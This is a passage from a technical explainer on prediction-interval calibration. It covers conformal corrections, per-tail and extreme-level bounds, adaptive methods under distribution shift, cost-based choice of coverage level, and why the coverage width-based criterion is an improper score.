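The intervals contain the peak wind on only six of the nine days. With m = 9 and c = 0.8, k is 8, and the eighth smallest score is 1.5. The forecaster therefore extends every future interval by 1.5 at each end, so a fitted range of 5 to 12 becomes 3.5 to 13.5. If the fitted intervals had been much too wide, the eighth smallest score would have been negative and both ends would have moved inward.

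### Why the guarantee holds

The proof assumes that the held-out points and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from the same source satisfy this. The model was fitted without any of these points, so their scores are exchangeable too.

Suppose that no two scores are equal. The new case's score is then equally likely to take any rank from 1 to m + 1 among all the scores. The corrected interval contains the new outcome exactly when the new score is no larger than the k-th smallest held-out score, which means that its rank is k or lower. The probability of this is k/(m + 1). Rounding (m + 1)c up to k adds less than one, so

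c ≤ k/(m + 1) < c + 1/(m + 1).

In the wind example, coverage is 8/10, exactly the stated 80%. With 1,000 held-out points and no ties between scores, average coverage is at most 0.1 percentage points above the stated level. Ties can push it higher. Romano and colleagues saw this with random forests on two datasets of Facebook comment counts, where the corrected intervals still covered too much.

The proof also shows why k depends on m + 1. With ten held-out points and a 90% level, rounding 11 × 0.9 up gives the tenth smallest score and a coverage of 10/11, or 91%. Using 10 × 0.9 instead would give the ninth smallest and a coverage of only 9/11, or 82%.

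The argument does not require the fitted quantiles to be accurate. A poor model's intervals still have the right average coverage, but they may be very wide. Romano and colleagues compared several methods on eleven datasets, using 90% intervals.

| Method | Coverage (%) | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Quantile network, uncorrected | 88.5 | 1.49 |
| Quantile network, corrected | 90.1 | 1.40 |
| Quantile forest, uncorrected | 92.6 | 2.23 |
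| Quantile forest, corrected | 90.3 | 1.41 |
| Network point forecast with a constant conformal margin | 89.9 | 2.16 |

The corrected models did well even though half of their training data went to the correction. The corrected networks had higher coverage and narrower intervals than the uncorrected ones, which is possible because the correction can narrow intervals on datasets where they cover too much. For the forests, Romano and colleagues also used cross-validation to choose the quantile levels before applying the correction, which probably explains part of the large drop in width. The method in the last row has the same guarantee as the corrected quantile models, but its intervals are about 50% wider because their width can't adapt to the difficulty of each case.

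### What an average guarantee leaves unfixed

A conformal correction moves every interval by the same amount, so it can't fix errors that differ from case to case. In the earlier example of slope errors, a 90% bound covered 97% of outcomes in the first half of cases and 77% in the second. Raising the bound by 0.18 everywhere restores the 90% average, but coverage is then about 98% in the first half and 82% in the second.

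A conformal correction would leave the intervals that covered 98% of calm days and 70% of stormy days almost unchanged, because their overall coverage was already exactly 90%. A forecaster who cares about storms could correct calm and stormy days separately, and the same proof would then apply to each group. For a 90% level, each group would need at least nine held-out days, and many more for a stable correction. This works only for groups the forecaster identifies in advance.

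Splitting the data also makes the original fit worse. If a forecaster with 200 examples and 20 coefficients holds out half the examples, κ rises from 0.1 to 0.2 and the expected squared error of the slopes roughly doubles. The correction makes up for the lower average coverage, but the intervals are wider and their coverage is less even than if all 200 examples had been used for the fit. When data are scarce, this is a strong reason to look for a correction that doesn't need a split.

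### Corrections that use all the data

Gibbs and colleagues developed three such corrections for linear quantile regression. The first searches for a better level and adds a ridge penalty, λ times the sum of the squared slopes, to the loss. The penalty stops the surface from following individual training points so closely, which removes the ceiling of 1 − κ.

Many combinations of penalty and level give the right leave-one-out coverage, and the method chooses the one whose misses are least related to any single feature. A large enough penalty can restore coverage without changing the level, but in simulations it tended to shrink the slopes too far. Adjusting both the penalty and the level gave more accurate slopes at every κ tested.

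The second correction replaces the fitted intercept with a constant. For each trial constant, the forecaster fits the slopes by quantile loss and measures leave-one-out coverage, then keeps the constant whose coverage is closest to the target. This also fails without a penalty when there are many features. At κ = 0.3 and above, the search almost always ended at the largest constant allowed, and the bound still covered too little. Larger constants didn't help, because the slopes change with the constant and partly cancel its effect. Gibbs and colleagues therefore add a ridge penalty here too.

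The third method, fixed dual thresholding, needs a new calculation for each forecast. It adds the new case to the training data with a trial outcome and finds that case's dual value, which never falls as the trial outcome rises. The bound is the highest trial outcome whose dual value is at or below a threshold. This threshold is the τ-quantile of the training points' dual values, which is about 0.4 in the earlier example with 200 training points, 20 coefficients and τ = 0.9. A threshold of zero would give the ordinary fit, which covers too little.

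An earlier method by the same three researchers drew the threshold at random between −(1 − τ) and τ. This makes average coverage exactly τ, but the bound depends heavily on the draw. In a simulation with 40 features and 200 examples, the average bound differed by a factor of almost 2.5 between low and high draws, and the miss rate ranged from about half to about twice the intended 10%. Two people with the same data and new case could get very different bounds, which is hard to defend if anyone has to act on them.

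Gibbs and colleagues compared these methods on the community crime and online news data described earlier, using 90% intervals. For conformalized quantile regression, they fitted the model on 75% of the training data and used the rest for the correction. They measured how unevenly misses were spread by finding the feature most strongly related to them. If a feature marks membership of a group, a value of zero on this measure means that the group's coverage is exactly 90%.

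| Method | Coverage | Median width | Unevenness of misses | New fit for each forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary quantile regression | Too low with many features | Not comparable | High | No |
| Conformalized quantile regression | About 90% | Intermediate | High | No |
| Adjusted level with penalty | About 90% | Narrowest | Moderate | No |
| Adjusted constant with penalty | About 90% | Narrowest | Moderate | No |
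| Fixed dual threshold | About 90% | Intermediate | Lowest | Yes |
| Random dual threshold | About 90% | Widest | Lowest | Yes |

With many features, intervals from the random threshold were up to twice as wide as those from the adjusted level. The fixed threshold spread misses almost as evenly as the random one, so there is little reason to accept the randomness. The adjusted level and constant spread misses somewhat less evenly because their penalties shrink the slopes, which makes the bound too high for some inputs and too low for others. Both still spread misses much more evenly than conformalized quantile regression, although they had an advantage because their penalties were chosen with this measure in mind.

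With the largest numbers of features, κ was about 0.25 or more on both datasets. Holding out data for a correction seems wasteful at such ratios. But the comparison covers only linear models on two datasets, and the shortcut for leave-one-out coverage requires a loss that is convex in the coefficients, so it doesn't work for neural networks or boosted trees. For those models, a held-out set remains the practical choice.

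### Controlling each tail

Conformalized quantile regression treats misses on either side the same, so all the misses of a 90% interval could be on one side. Romano and colleagues give a version that prevents this by calculating separate scores for the two ends. For a 90% interval, the forecaster sorts the m scores for each end and takes the one whose rank is 0.95(m + 1), rounded up. (The theorem as printed leaves out the "+ 1", but its proof needs it.) The ranking argument then applies to each end separately, so on average at most 5% of outcomes fall below the interval and at most 5% above it.

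On the eleven datasets, the stronger guarantee increased the average interval width from 1.40 to 1.58 for the networks and from 1.41 to 1.57 for the forests, with little change in overall coverage.

In *Conformal Prediction Intervals with Tail-Specific Guarantees*, Cuonzo and Deliu (2026) show what can go wrong without it. They simulated data with a long lower tail and started from 90% intervals that wrongly assumed normal errors. The table gives averages over 500 simulations.

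| Method | Outcomes above the lower end (%) | Outcomes below the upper end (%) | Outcomes inside (%) | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 93.7 | 100.0 | 93.7 | 3.02 |
| Conformalized quantile regression | 91.1 | 100.0 | 91.1 | 2.43 |
| Separate correction of each end | 95.4 | 96.9 | 92.3 | 2.74 |

The uncorrected intervals covered too much overall, so the standard correction narrowed them at both ends. This raised the share of outcomes below the lower end from 6.3% to 8.9%, further from the intended 5%, while still leaving almost none above the upper end. Correcting each end separately moved the lower end down and the upper end further in. The imbalance would normally be smaller if the original quantiles had been fitted with quantile loss, because they could then follow the skew.

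The correction should keep the sign of negative scores. Cuonzo and Deliu also tested a version that sets them to zero, which can widen an interval but never narrow it. The upper end therefore stayed too high, and the average width rose to 3.36.

In finance, the lower tail often matters most. Cuonzo and Deliu forecast daily returns for three exchange-traded funds, aiming for 10% of returns to fall below the interval's lower end. Both a standard volatility model and the usual two-sided conformal correction put that end too high, so returns fell below it too often. Correcting each end separately came closest to the target.

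### Very high levels

Conformal corrections need a lot of held-out data when misses must be very rare. For a one-sided 99.9% bound, the required rank is 0.999(m + 1), rounded up, where m is the number of held-out points. With 500 points, the required rank is 501, which is more than the number of scores, so only an infinite bound satisfies the guarantee. A finite bound requires 0.001(m + 1) to be at least 1, so m must be at least 999. Controlling both ends of a 99.9% interval separately takes at least 1,999 points, because each end has to reach 99.95%.

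With 999 points, the correction is the largest score, so the bound depends on a single observation. The guarantee holds on average, but in about one calibration sample in twenty the bound will miss at least three times as often as it should.

Pasche, Lam and Engelke (2025), in *Extreme Conformal Prediction*, get around this limit by fitting a curve to the largest scores and extending it beyond the data. Extreme-value theory shows that, for a wide range of distributions, the scores S above a high threshold u approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution:

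P(S > s) ≈ P(S > u) · (1 + ξ(s − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ).

The scale σ measures how far scores typically exceed the threshold, and the shape ξ measures how heavy the tail is. Suppose that 5% of scores exceed a threshold of 2 and that σ is 1. The 99.99% quantile of the scores is 10.6 if ξ is 0.1 and 14.3 if ξ is 0.2. With 1,000 held-out points, 50 scores lie above the threshold, which is too few to reliably tell these two shapes apart.

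Pasche and colleagues allow for this uncertainty by using the upper end of a confidence interval for the quantile. For a 99.9% bound, they can use an upper limit that exceeds the 99.95% quantile with 99.95% confidence. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 99.9%.

Pasche and colleagues simulated bounds at levels from 99.9% to 99.999% with 1,000 to 10,000 held-out points. Using the estimated quantile itself as the bound often gave too little coverage, especially with small samples. The most cautious type of upper limit reached the target in nearly every setting, though it often covered too much. It was also hard to calculate, and the calculation failed in up to 85% of runs in the most extreme setting with 1,000 points. They recommend a resampling method as a fallback.

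Another test used one-day-ahead forecasts of the flow of the river Aare in Bern, with ten years of data for the correction and 38 years for testing. A standard conformal bound at 99.99% needs at least 9,999 days of correction data, or about 27 years, to be finite, so here it was infinite. At some less extreme levels, the standard correction was finite but made coverage worse than in the original forecasts. The extreme-value bounds were finite and met the target at every level, for all the forecasting models tested. At 99.99%, however, a bound with exactly the right coverage would have only 1.4 expected misses in the whole test period, so this is weak evidence at the level where the method is most needed. Unlike the standard guarantee, this one also depends on the curve being right beyond the largest observed score, which the data can't confirm.

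### Changing conditions

The guarantees so far all require new cases to resemble the held-out ones, so they can fail when conditions change. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed adjusting the level after every outcome. Let α be the intended miss rate, such as 10%, and α_t the miss rate that the forecaster uses to construct the interval at step t. The update is

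α_(t+1) = α_t + γ(α − err_t),

where err_t is 1 if the interval missed and 0 if it didn't. The step size γ controls how quickly the level reacts.

Suppose γ = 0.005, the value Gibbs and Candès used, and α_1 = 0.1. If the first interval misses, α_2 falls to 0.1 + 0.005 × (0.1 − 1) = 0.0955, so the next interval is slightly wider. If that one contains the outcome, α_3 rises to 0.0955 + 0.005 × 0.1 = 0.0960. One miss therefore lowers the level as much as nine successes raise it, and the level settles only when 10% of intervals miss.

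The long-run miss rate is close to α for any sequence of outcomes, even one chosen to make the method fail. If α_t falls below zero, the interval becomes infinite and can't miss, so α_t rises. If α_t goes above one, the interval is empty and must miss, so α_t falls. α_t therefore always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Its total change over T steps is γ times the sum of the differences α − err_t. Because this change is bounded, the average difference approaches zero as T grows. With the values above, the miss rate over T steps is within 181/T of 0.1.

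This guarantee is weaker than it sounds. The guarantee needs 18,100 steps, or nearly 50 years of daily forecasts, to ensure that average coverage is within one percentage point of 90%. It also relies on infinite and empty intervals as a last resort. Because it concerns only average coverage, it allows long periods of low coverage if long periods of high coverage offset them.

Gibbs and Candès found that the method performed much better in practice. They forecast the volatility of 12 stocks and showed four for which a fixed level clearly failed. For Fannie Mae, coverage with a fixed level fell sharply during the 2008 financial crisis. With the adaptive method, coverage over two-year windows stayed within the range expected by chance. They also reconstructed county-level forecasts from the 2020 US presidential election, with counties reporting from east to west. Coverage with a fixed level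 dropped whenever a new time zone began to report, while coverage stayed close to 90% with the adaptive method.

Even with the adaptive updates, coverage swung much more widely when the errors were not divided by each stock's predicted volatility. The updates work best as a small correction to intervals that already follow most of the changes in spread.

The step size is also hard to choose. If it is too small, the level reacts slowly, and if it is too large, the intervals jump between too wide and too narrow. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) bounds short-term coverage error without requiring the size of the change to be known. As Cuonzo and Deliu describe it, the method runs several step sizes in parallel and gives more weight to those that have performed well recently.

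A more recent comparison is less encouraging about short-term coverage. In *Volatility-Corrected Prediction Intervals*, Cho and Matteson (2026) tested corrections to three pretrained models, Chronos, Moirai and TimesFM, on four series. They calculated the coverage of 80% intervals over every run of 100 forecasts. The local error is how far this coverage typically was from 80%. Even perfect intervals would have a local error of about 4 percentage points if misses were independent. The table shows some of the results, including those for a correction they propose.

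| Series, model and steps ahead | Local error, uncorrected (points) | Local error, adaptive (points) | Local error, volatility correction (points) | Average coverage, uncorrected (%) | Average coverage, adaptive (%) | Average coverage, volatility correction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bike rentals, Chronos, 1–4 | 7.9 | 10.0 | 5.1 | 79.6 | 80.3 | 82.3 |
| Colorado River flow, Chronos, 1–4 | 8.9 | 19.2 | 6.2 | 82.2 | 80.4 | 80.3 |
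| Electricity demand, Chronos, 1–4 | 8.0 | 15.4 | 5.7 | 76.2 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| Electricity demand, TimesFM, 9–16 | 16.7 | 18.0 | 6.2 | 66.4 | 78.7 | 80.0 |

Adaptive conformal inference brought average coverage close to the intended 80%, but it had a larger local error than the uncorrected forecasts in all 36 combinations of series, model and forecast distance. In the last row, it raised average coverage by 12 percentage points and made the intervals 47% wider, but coverage in a typical run of 100 forecasts was further from 80% than without the correction.

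One reason is that the correction adjusts slowly. At the step size used, a miss changes the working miss rate by only 0.4 percentage points, however large the miss. Cho and Matteson tried other step sizes, but even the best didn't consistently come close to their own method. The models' own intervals already widen and narrow with the predicted spread, so a forecaster whose average coverage is acceptable may do better to leave them uncorrected.

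The volatility correction uses the size of each error as well as whether the interval missed. It divides recent errors by the model's predicted spread, then forecasts the size of the next scaled error with GARCH, a standard model of volatility in finance. If recent errors have been twice as large as predicted, the next interval widens substantially. This correction gave the lowest local error in nearly every combination, often with narrower intervals than the adaptive method.

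In return, the forecaster gives up the guarantee, because the correction depends on the volatility model being roughly right. The correction's advantage was smaller for 95% intervals several steps ahead, where GARCH forecasts move back towards the long-run average. On the Colorado River series, adaptive conformal inference became competitive at the 95% level.

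## Choosing the level from the cost of a miss and the cost of width

A conformal correction can give a bound almost any average coverage, so the forecaster still has to choose the level by weighing the cost of a miss against the cost of extra width. If both costs are proportional to the size of the error, a simple ratio gives the lowest-cost level, and uncertainty about the fit doesn't justify covering more. Covering more can be justified if the cost of a miss rises steeply with its size.

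### What over-covering can mean

Advice to "over-cover" can refer to three different practices. One is to choose a higher stated level. For example, a wind farm operator who decides that 90% intervals for peak wind leave too much risk could ask for 98% intervals instead. If these contain 98% of outcomes, they don't over-cover, and anyone who reads the label knows how often to expect a miss.

The operator could also widen only the side where misses are expensive. If high winds damage turbines while low winds only reduce output, the interval could run from the 5% quantile to the 99% quantile. Its stated level is then 94%, with 5% of outcomes below it and 1% above. Correcting each end separately keeps both shares accurate on average.

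Finally, the operator could keep the 90% label and widen the intervals until they contain 98% of outcomes. Of these options, only this one is over-coverage, and it makes the label misleading.

The label matters less when the person who sets the bound is the only one who uses it. That person only has to decide where to put the bound.

### The critical ratio

Suppose a grid operator orders backup power a day ahead. Each unit of shortfall costs 9, because the operator has to buy power at the last minute, and each unneeded unit costs 1. Let F(q) be the probability that the need is at or below the order q. As with the quantile loss, the cheapest order is the one where the expected waste from ordering slightly more equals the expected saving:

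F(q) = 9 · (1 − F(q)), so F(q) = 0.9.

In general, if a unit of shortfall costs a and a unit of excess costs b, the cheapest bound is the quantile at level

a/(a + b).

This is the critical ratio. Christoffersen and Diebold (1997) derive it in *Optimal Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss* and note that it holds for any distribution. The operator's cost is 10 times the quantile loss at level 0.9, so fitting a quantile at the critical ratio minimises the cost directly. In operations research this is the newsvendor problem, named after a seller who has to buy newspapers before knowing how many people will want one.

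The relevant costs are the losses from being wrong, which are usually smaller than full prices. A shop that makes a sandwich for 2 and sells it for 5 loses 3 in profit when it is one sandwich short, and 2 when it has one left over. The critical ratio is 3/(3 + 2) = 3/5, so the shop should expect to run short on 40% of days.

For a normally distributed outcome with standard deviation σ, Christoffersen and Diebold show that the lowest expected cost is (a + b)σφ(z), where z is the standard normal quantile at the critical ratio and φ is the normal density. With costs of 9 and 1 and σ = 1, this is 1.755. The table shows the effect of moving away from the best bound.

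| Bound | Coverage (%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.28 | 61.1 | 3.020 |
| 0.78 | 78.3 | 2.023 |
| 1.28 | 90.0 | 1.755 |
| 1.78 | 96.3 | 1.931 |
| 2.28 | 98.9 | 2.320 |

Setting the bound half a unit too low adds 0.27 to the cost, while setting it half a unit too high adds 0.18. The slope of the cost at any bound is ten times the gap between that bound's coverage and 90%. As in the earlier example of slope errors, coverage changes faster below the best bound than above it, so setting the bound too low raises the cost more than setting it too high by the same amount.

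The comparison reverses when errors are measured in points of coverage. A bound with 95% coverage has a higher cost (1.854) than one with 85% coverage (1.813), because the bound must rise by 0.36 to gain five points from 90% but fall by only 0.25 to lose five.

The cost curve is fairly flat near its minimum, so rough estimates of a and b are usually good enough. If a shortfall really costs 19 times as much as an excess, the right level is 95%, and using 90% instead raises the expected cost by 8%.

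Christoffersen and Diebold also compare a margin that follows the changing spread with a fixed margin based on the long-run spread. In very calm periods, the fixed margin can be worse than no margin. With costs of 9 and 1, this happens when the standard deviation falls below about a third of its long-run value. The fixed margin then wastes about 1.28 on nearly every occasion, which is more than the operator would lose by ordering the average.

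### Uncertainty about the fit

A fitted bound is never exactly right, and the table shows that a bound that is too low is worse than one that is too high by the same amount. This is a reason to raise the bound enough to restore the coverage lost to fitting errors, but not a reason for over-coverage.

Suppose the outcome is standard normal and the fitted bound is m + E, where m is a number the forecaster chooses and E is a normal estimation error with mean zero and variance 0.29, independent of the outcome. This is the variance that slope errors produced in the earlier example with one coefficient for every ten training examples. The bound covers the outcome Y when Y − E is at or below m. Since Y − E has variance 1.29, the cheapest m is its 0.9-quantile:

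m = 1.28 × √1.29 ≈ 1.46.

Average coverage at this value is exactly 90%. With m left at 1.28, it would be 87.0%.

| Choice of m | Average coverage (%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1.28, ignoring estimation error | 87.0 | 2.018 |
| 1.46, the cheapest | 90.0 | 1.993 |
| 1.87, covering more | 95.0 | 2.105 |

Estimation error raises the expected cost from 1.755 to 2.018, and the allowance for it removes only about a tenth of that increase. Improving the fit would lower the expected cost far more than improving the margin. Raising coverage further, to 95%, gives a higher expected cost than ignoring the estimation error.

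The result doesn't depend on normal distributions. Raising m slightly adds 1 per unit to the cost when the bound covers the outcome and saves 9 per unit when it doesn't, whatever the reason for the miss. These effects balance on average at the minimum, so average coverage there must equal the critical ratio. A conformal correction aimed at that ratio, with plenty of held-out data, therefore puts the bound close to the lowest-cost position that a constant shift can reach.

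Research on stock control reaches the same conclusion from the other direction. Prak, Teunter and Syntetos (2017), in *On the Calculation of Safety Stocks when Demand is Forecasted*, study a warehouse whose deliveries take L weeks to arrive. Weekly demand is independent, with standard deviation σ and a constant mean that the manager estimates from the last M weeks. The variance of the forecast error for total demand over the L weeks is

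Lσ² + L²σ²/M.

The last term contains L² because the estimated mean is wrong by the same amount every week, so the errors add up instead of partly cancelling. Prak and colleagues found that textbooks either leave this term out or use L where L² belongs.

With a three-week wait and a 12-week average, safety stock (the margin above expected demand) calculated without the term would have to be 12% larger to meet its target. A manager aiming to avoid running out in 95% of delivery cycles would succeed in about 93%. With a four-week wait and an eight-week average, using L instead of L² gives 92%, or roughly 60% more shortages than planned. In simulations with a million repetitions, the corrected stock was larger than the textbook stock and met the 95% target without overshooting it for every length of average tested.

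When the manager also has to estimate σ, Prak and colleagues replace the normal quantile with one from Student's t-distribution, which has heavier tails. With eight weeks of data, the multiplier for a 95% target rises from 1.645 to 1.895, and average coverage is again exactly 95%.

Minimising expected cost is slightly different from matching coverage to the critical ratio. *Confidence-based Optimization for the Newsvendor Problem* (2012) describes an approach that averages the cost over possible errors in the estimated demand parameters, which leads to a deliberately biased order. The bias need not raise coverage above the critical ratio. Suppose an operator with costs of 9 and 1, and so a critical ratio of 90%, sets the bound at the average of eight past outcomes plus a fixed multiple of their standard deviation. For normal outcomes, the multiple with the lowest expected cost gives average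 coverage of 88.4%. A higher multiple raises the bound most when the estimated spread is large, which is often when the bound is already too high.

### Costs that are not proportional

The critical ratio gives the best level only for costs of a certain shape. Gneiting's *Quantiles as optimal point forecasts* (2011) describes the full class of costs for which a fixed quantile level is best, which includes more than proportional costs. For example, if the operator pays 9 for each unit by which the square of a positive outcome exceeds the square of the bound, and 1 for each unit by which it falls short, the best level is still 90%, because squaring positive numbers doesn't change their order. For costs outside this class, the best level depends on the distribution.

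One such cost is the "linex" function that Christoffersen and Diebold analyse, which is roughly exponential for shortfalls and roughly linear for excesses. If x is the outcome minus the bound, the cost is proportional to

exp(ax) − ax − 1.

For a normal outcome, the best bound lies (a/2)σ² above the mean, so the margin grows with the variance instead of the standard deviation. If a = 2.56, the best coverage is 90% when σ is 1. If σ doubles, the best margin quadruples and the best coverage rises to 99.5%. In this case, a forecaster should cover more when conditions are volatile or the fit is uncertain.

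When the penalty grows with the square of the distance between the outcome and the bound, the bound that minimises it is called an expectile. *Evaluating Quantile-Bounded and Expectile-Bounded Interval Forecasts* (Taylor, 2021) argues for expectiles on the grounds that a quantile gives no information about how far outcomes may fall beyond it. With the variance held at 1, replacing a normal distribution with a heavy-tailed one (Student's t with four degrees of freedom) lowers the 90% quantile from 1.28 to 1.08. The expectile that equals 1.28 for the normal distribution rises to 1.32.

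However, squaring the penalties on both sides doesn't by itself call for more coverage. Taylor gives 0.966 as the expectile level for the normal 90% quantile, so 90% coverage is the best choice only if squared shortfalls are penalized 28 times as heavily as squared excesses. If they are penalized nine times as heavily, the best coverage is only 81%, because squaring also increases the penalty for large excesses.

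A fixed charge per miss, such as a fine or the cost of restarting a machine, does raise the best level. If each miss costs K on top of the charges of a and b per unit, the best bound satisfies

F(q) = (a + K · f(q))/(a + b),

where f is the density of outcomes. With costs of 9 and 1 and a fixed charge of 5, the best coverage for a standard normal outcome is 95.1%. The forecaster should then aim for 95% and label the bound accordingly.

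The next table adds the earlier estimation error to each kind of cost.

| Cost | Best bound, exact fit | Best coverage, exact fit (%) | Best bound, uncertain fit | Best average coverage, uncertain fit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional, 9 to 1 | 1.28 | 90.0 | 1.46 | 90.0 |
| Proportional plus 5 per miss | 1.65 | 95.1 | 1.84 | 94.7 |
| Squared, 9 to 1 | 0.86 | 80.6 | 0.98 | 80.6 |
| Linex, a = 2.56 | 1.28 | 90.0 | 1.65 | 92.7 |

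The best bound rises in every row, but uncertainty about the fit raises the best coverage only with the linex loss. With a fixed penalty per miss, the best coverage falls slightly, because errors in the fit spread misses over a wider range and each bit of extra width prevents fewer of them. Uncertainty about the fit therefore justifies over-coverage only if the forecaster also believes that large misses are disproportionately bad.

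### Promises and distrust of the model

Even with proportional costs, a contract or regulator may require high confidence that the particular fitted bound in use covers at least 90%. Average coverage then has to be higher than 90%, because an average of 90% over many training sets allows almost half of the individual fits to cover less. Tolerance intervals are designed to meet this requirement.

Distrust of the model is another reason to set a higher bound, because the allowance of 1.46 is right only if the forecaster knows how large the estimation errors are and the noise has the expected spread. Suppose the forecaster believes there is an 80% chance that the standard deviation is 1, as the model implies, and a 20% chance that conditions have changed and it is 2. With costs of 9 and 1, the bound with the lowest expected cost is 1.49. It covers 93.2% of outcomes if the model is right and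 77.2% if it is not, which averages to 90%. On a test set from ordinary conditions, the bound would cover more than 90% of outcomes, but that would not be a reason to lower it.

A forecaster who can't put probabilities on such changes could plan for the worst case. Suppose the operator trusts only the mean and standard deviation, and chooses the bound whose expected cost is lowest under the least favourable distribution that has them. With σ = 1 and costs of 9 and 1, this bound is 1.33 above the mean, hardly higher than the normal distribution's 1.28, so doubt about the shape matters much less here than doubt about the spread. *Newsvendor under Ambiguity and Misspecification* (2024) points out that the mean and variance can also be wrong, because there are too few data or because demand has shifted, and that orders designed to guard only against an unknown shape may then perform badly.

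*A Conformal Approach to Feature-based Newsvendor under Model Misspecification* (2024) offers another way to act on such doubts, by putting a confidence interval around the estimated quantile at the critical ratio. A decision maker can then lean towards the upper or lower limit, depending on the situation. The interval usefully measures how well the data determine the bound, but when costs are proportional, routinely ordering the upper limit would exceed the cheapest level.

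### The interval score

The interval score, which goes back to a 1972 paper by Robert Winkler, extends the same reasoning to complete intervals. It is the interval's width plus a penalty of 2/(1 − c) for each unit by which the outcome falls outside the interval. Lower scores are better. For a 90% interval the penalty is 20 per unit, so an interval from 4 to 15 scores 11 if it contains the outcome and 11 + 20 × 2 = 51 if the outcome is 17.

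Taylor writes the score as the sum of two quantile losses, one for each end of the interval, divided by the probability of missing on one side. For a 90% interval, the expected score is therefore lowest when the ends are the true 5% and 95% quantiles. At either end, falling short of the outcome by one unit adds 19 times as much to the score as extending one unit past it.

The table shows the expected score of 90% intervals for a standard normal outcome when a forecaster makes them too narrow or too wide.

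| Actual coverage (%) | Width | Average penalty | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 2.56 | 1.89 | 4.46 |
| 85 | 2.88 | 1.34 | 4.22 |
| 90 | 3.29 | 0.84 | 4.13 |
| 95 | 3.92 | 0.38 | 4.30 |
| 99 | 5.15 | 0.06 | 5.21 |

Needless width makes the score worse, and much worse at 99%. Covering five points too much again worsens the score slightly more than covering five points too little.

A score like this also penalizes useless intervals that pass coverage tests. Taylor describes a forecaster who reaches the right coverage by choosing at random between intervals that lie above every possible outcome, lie below every possible outcome or span the whole range. These forecasts pass even a standard test by Christoffersen that looks for patterns in the misses, but their interval score is poor.

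The standard interval score is a poor guide for a user whose cost ratio isn't 19 to 1, or whose costs differ between the two ends of the interval. Such a user is better served by the sum of the quantile losses at the two levels that match their costs.

### A criterion that penalises only under-coverage

Many engineers have used a different rule, the coverage width-based criterion (CWC), which Abbas Khosravi and colleagues proposed for electricity forecasting. If W is the average width of the intervals and p their measured coverage, the criterion is

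W if p is at least c,

W · (1 + exp(η(c − p))) if p is below c.

Lower scores are better, and the user chooses the positive number η. With η = 50, intervals that cover 88% instead of 90% have their width multiplied by 1 + e, or about 3.7. Intervals that cover too much are scored on width alone. The multiplier jumps from 1 to 2 as soon as coverage falls below the target, so a single extra miss in a test set can double the score.

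Pinson and Tastu (2014), in *Discussion of "Prediction intervals for short-term wind farm generation forecasts"*, objected that the coverage width-based criterion (CWC) isn't proper. A forecaster can't expect to improve a proper score by issuing anything other than the true quantiles. Khosravi and colleagues had used CWC both to tune their models and to compare them with rival methods, so Pinson and Tastu argued that the quality of their results was hard to judge.

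Their counterexample uses outcomes between 0 and 1 with density 12(x − ½)², which is zero in the middle and highest at the edges. The perfect central 90% interval runs from 0.017 to 0.983. Its coverage is exactly 90%, so its CWC equals its width, 0.966. A second forecaster ignores the distribution and issues the whole range from 0 to 1 on a random 90% of occasions, and the single point 0.5 on the rest. These forecasts also cover 90% of outcomes, but their average width is only 0.9, so their CWC is better.

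| Intervals | Coverage (%) | CWC | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect, 0.017 to 0.983 | 90 | 0.966 | 0.983 |
| Whole range or a single point, at random | 90 | 0.900 | 1.650 |

The interval score ranks them correctly because the point 0.5 is far from most outcomes, and each of those misses adds a large penalty.

The distribution in this example is unusual, and mixing full and empty intervals wouldn't work if outcomes had the same normal distribution every time. But CWC can also mislead in a more ordinary setting. Suppose half of all days are calm, with normal errors of standard deviation 1, and half are stormy, with a standard deviation of 3. Accurate 90% intervals have an average width of 6.58. A forecaster can reduce this to 6.27 by covering 96% of outcomes on calm days and only 84% on stormy ones, because an extra point of coverage adds less width on calm days. Overall coverage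 is still 90%, so CWC rates the second set better, even though it performs worst on stormy days, which matter most. The interval score is better for the accurate intervals, at 8.25 compared with 8.58.

The formula also has a more basic flaw. An interval of zero width has a CWC of zero, the best possible value, even if it never contains the outcome, because the formula multiplies the width by the penalty for low coverage.

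Wan, Xu and colleagues (2014) published a second critical discussion, *Discussion of "Combined Nonparametric Prediction Intervals for Wind Power Generation"*, in the same journal issue. Khosravi and Nahavandi (2014) replied to both in a short note, *Closure to the Discussion of "Prediction Intervals for Short-Term Wind Farm Generation Forecasts"*, which analyses how the criterion affected the quality of the intervals they had reported and discusses other ways to construct and evaluate intervals. The reply doesn't alter the counterexample, which follows from the formula alone. MAPIE, a Python library for prediction intervals, still includes a version of the criterion, a coverage width-based score, and refers users to a 2010 paper by Khosravi, Nahavandi and Creighton.

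### Coverage as a minimum requirement

CWC is a softer form of a common rule, which is to reject any method whose coverage is below the stated level and, from the rest, choose the one with the narrowest intervals. Askanazi, Diebold and colleagues (2018), in *On the Comparison of Interval Forecasts*, argue against using this rule to compare forecasts. They consider a researcher who has to choose the better of two long series of intervals with the same stated level.

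The rule can be derived from a game in which a forecaster chooses an interval and an opponent then sets the penalty for each point of missing coverage, anywhere from zero to infinity. If the interval covers too little, the opponent sets an infinite penalty. If it covers too much, the shortfall is negative and any positive penalty would reward the forecaster, so the opponent sets the penalty to zero. The forecaster's best choice is therefore the shortest interval with exactly the stated coverage.

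That advice is reasonable for someone who knows the true distribution, but it works badly for judging real forecasts, which are nearly always somewhat off. An interval with 89.9% coverage would rank below every interval that reaches 90%, however wide. Two methods with 85% and 60% coverage would both score infinitely badly, so the rule couldn't separate them. The rule also doesn't penalize over-coverage itself. Askanazi and colleagues see no compelling reason to rule out a forecast because it covers slightly less than its stated level.

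A finite penalty for missing coverage allows a trade-off between coverage and width, but the right penalty is hard to find. For a normal outcome, reducing coverage from 95% to 94% makes the interval about 4% narrower. The penalty for a point of missing coverage must therefore be at least as large as the penalty for 4% extra width, or forecasters would gain by understating their uncertainty. At 90% coverage, the figure is about 3%, and it also depends on the shape of the distribution, which the researcher doesn't know.

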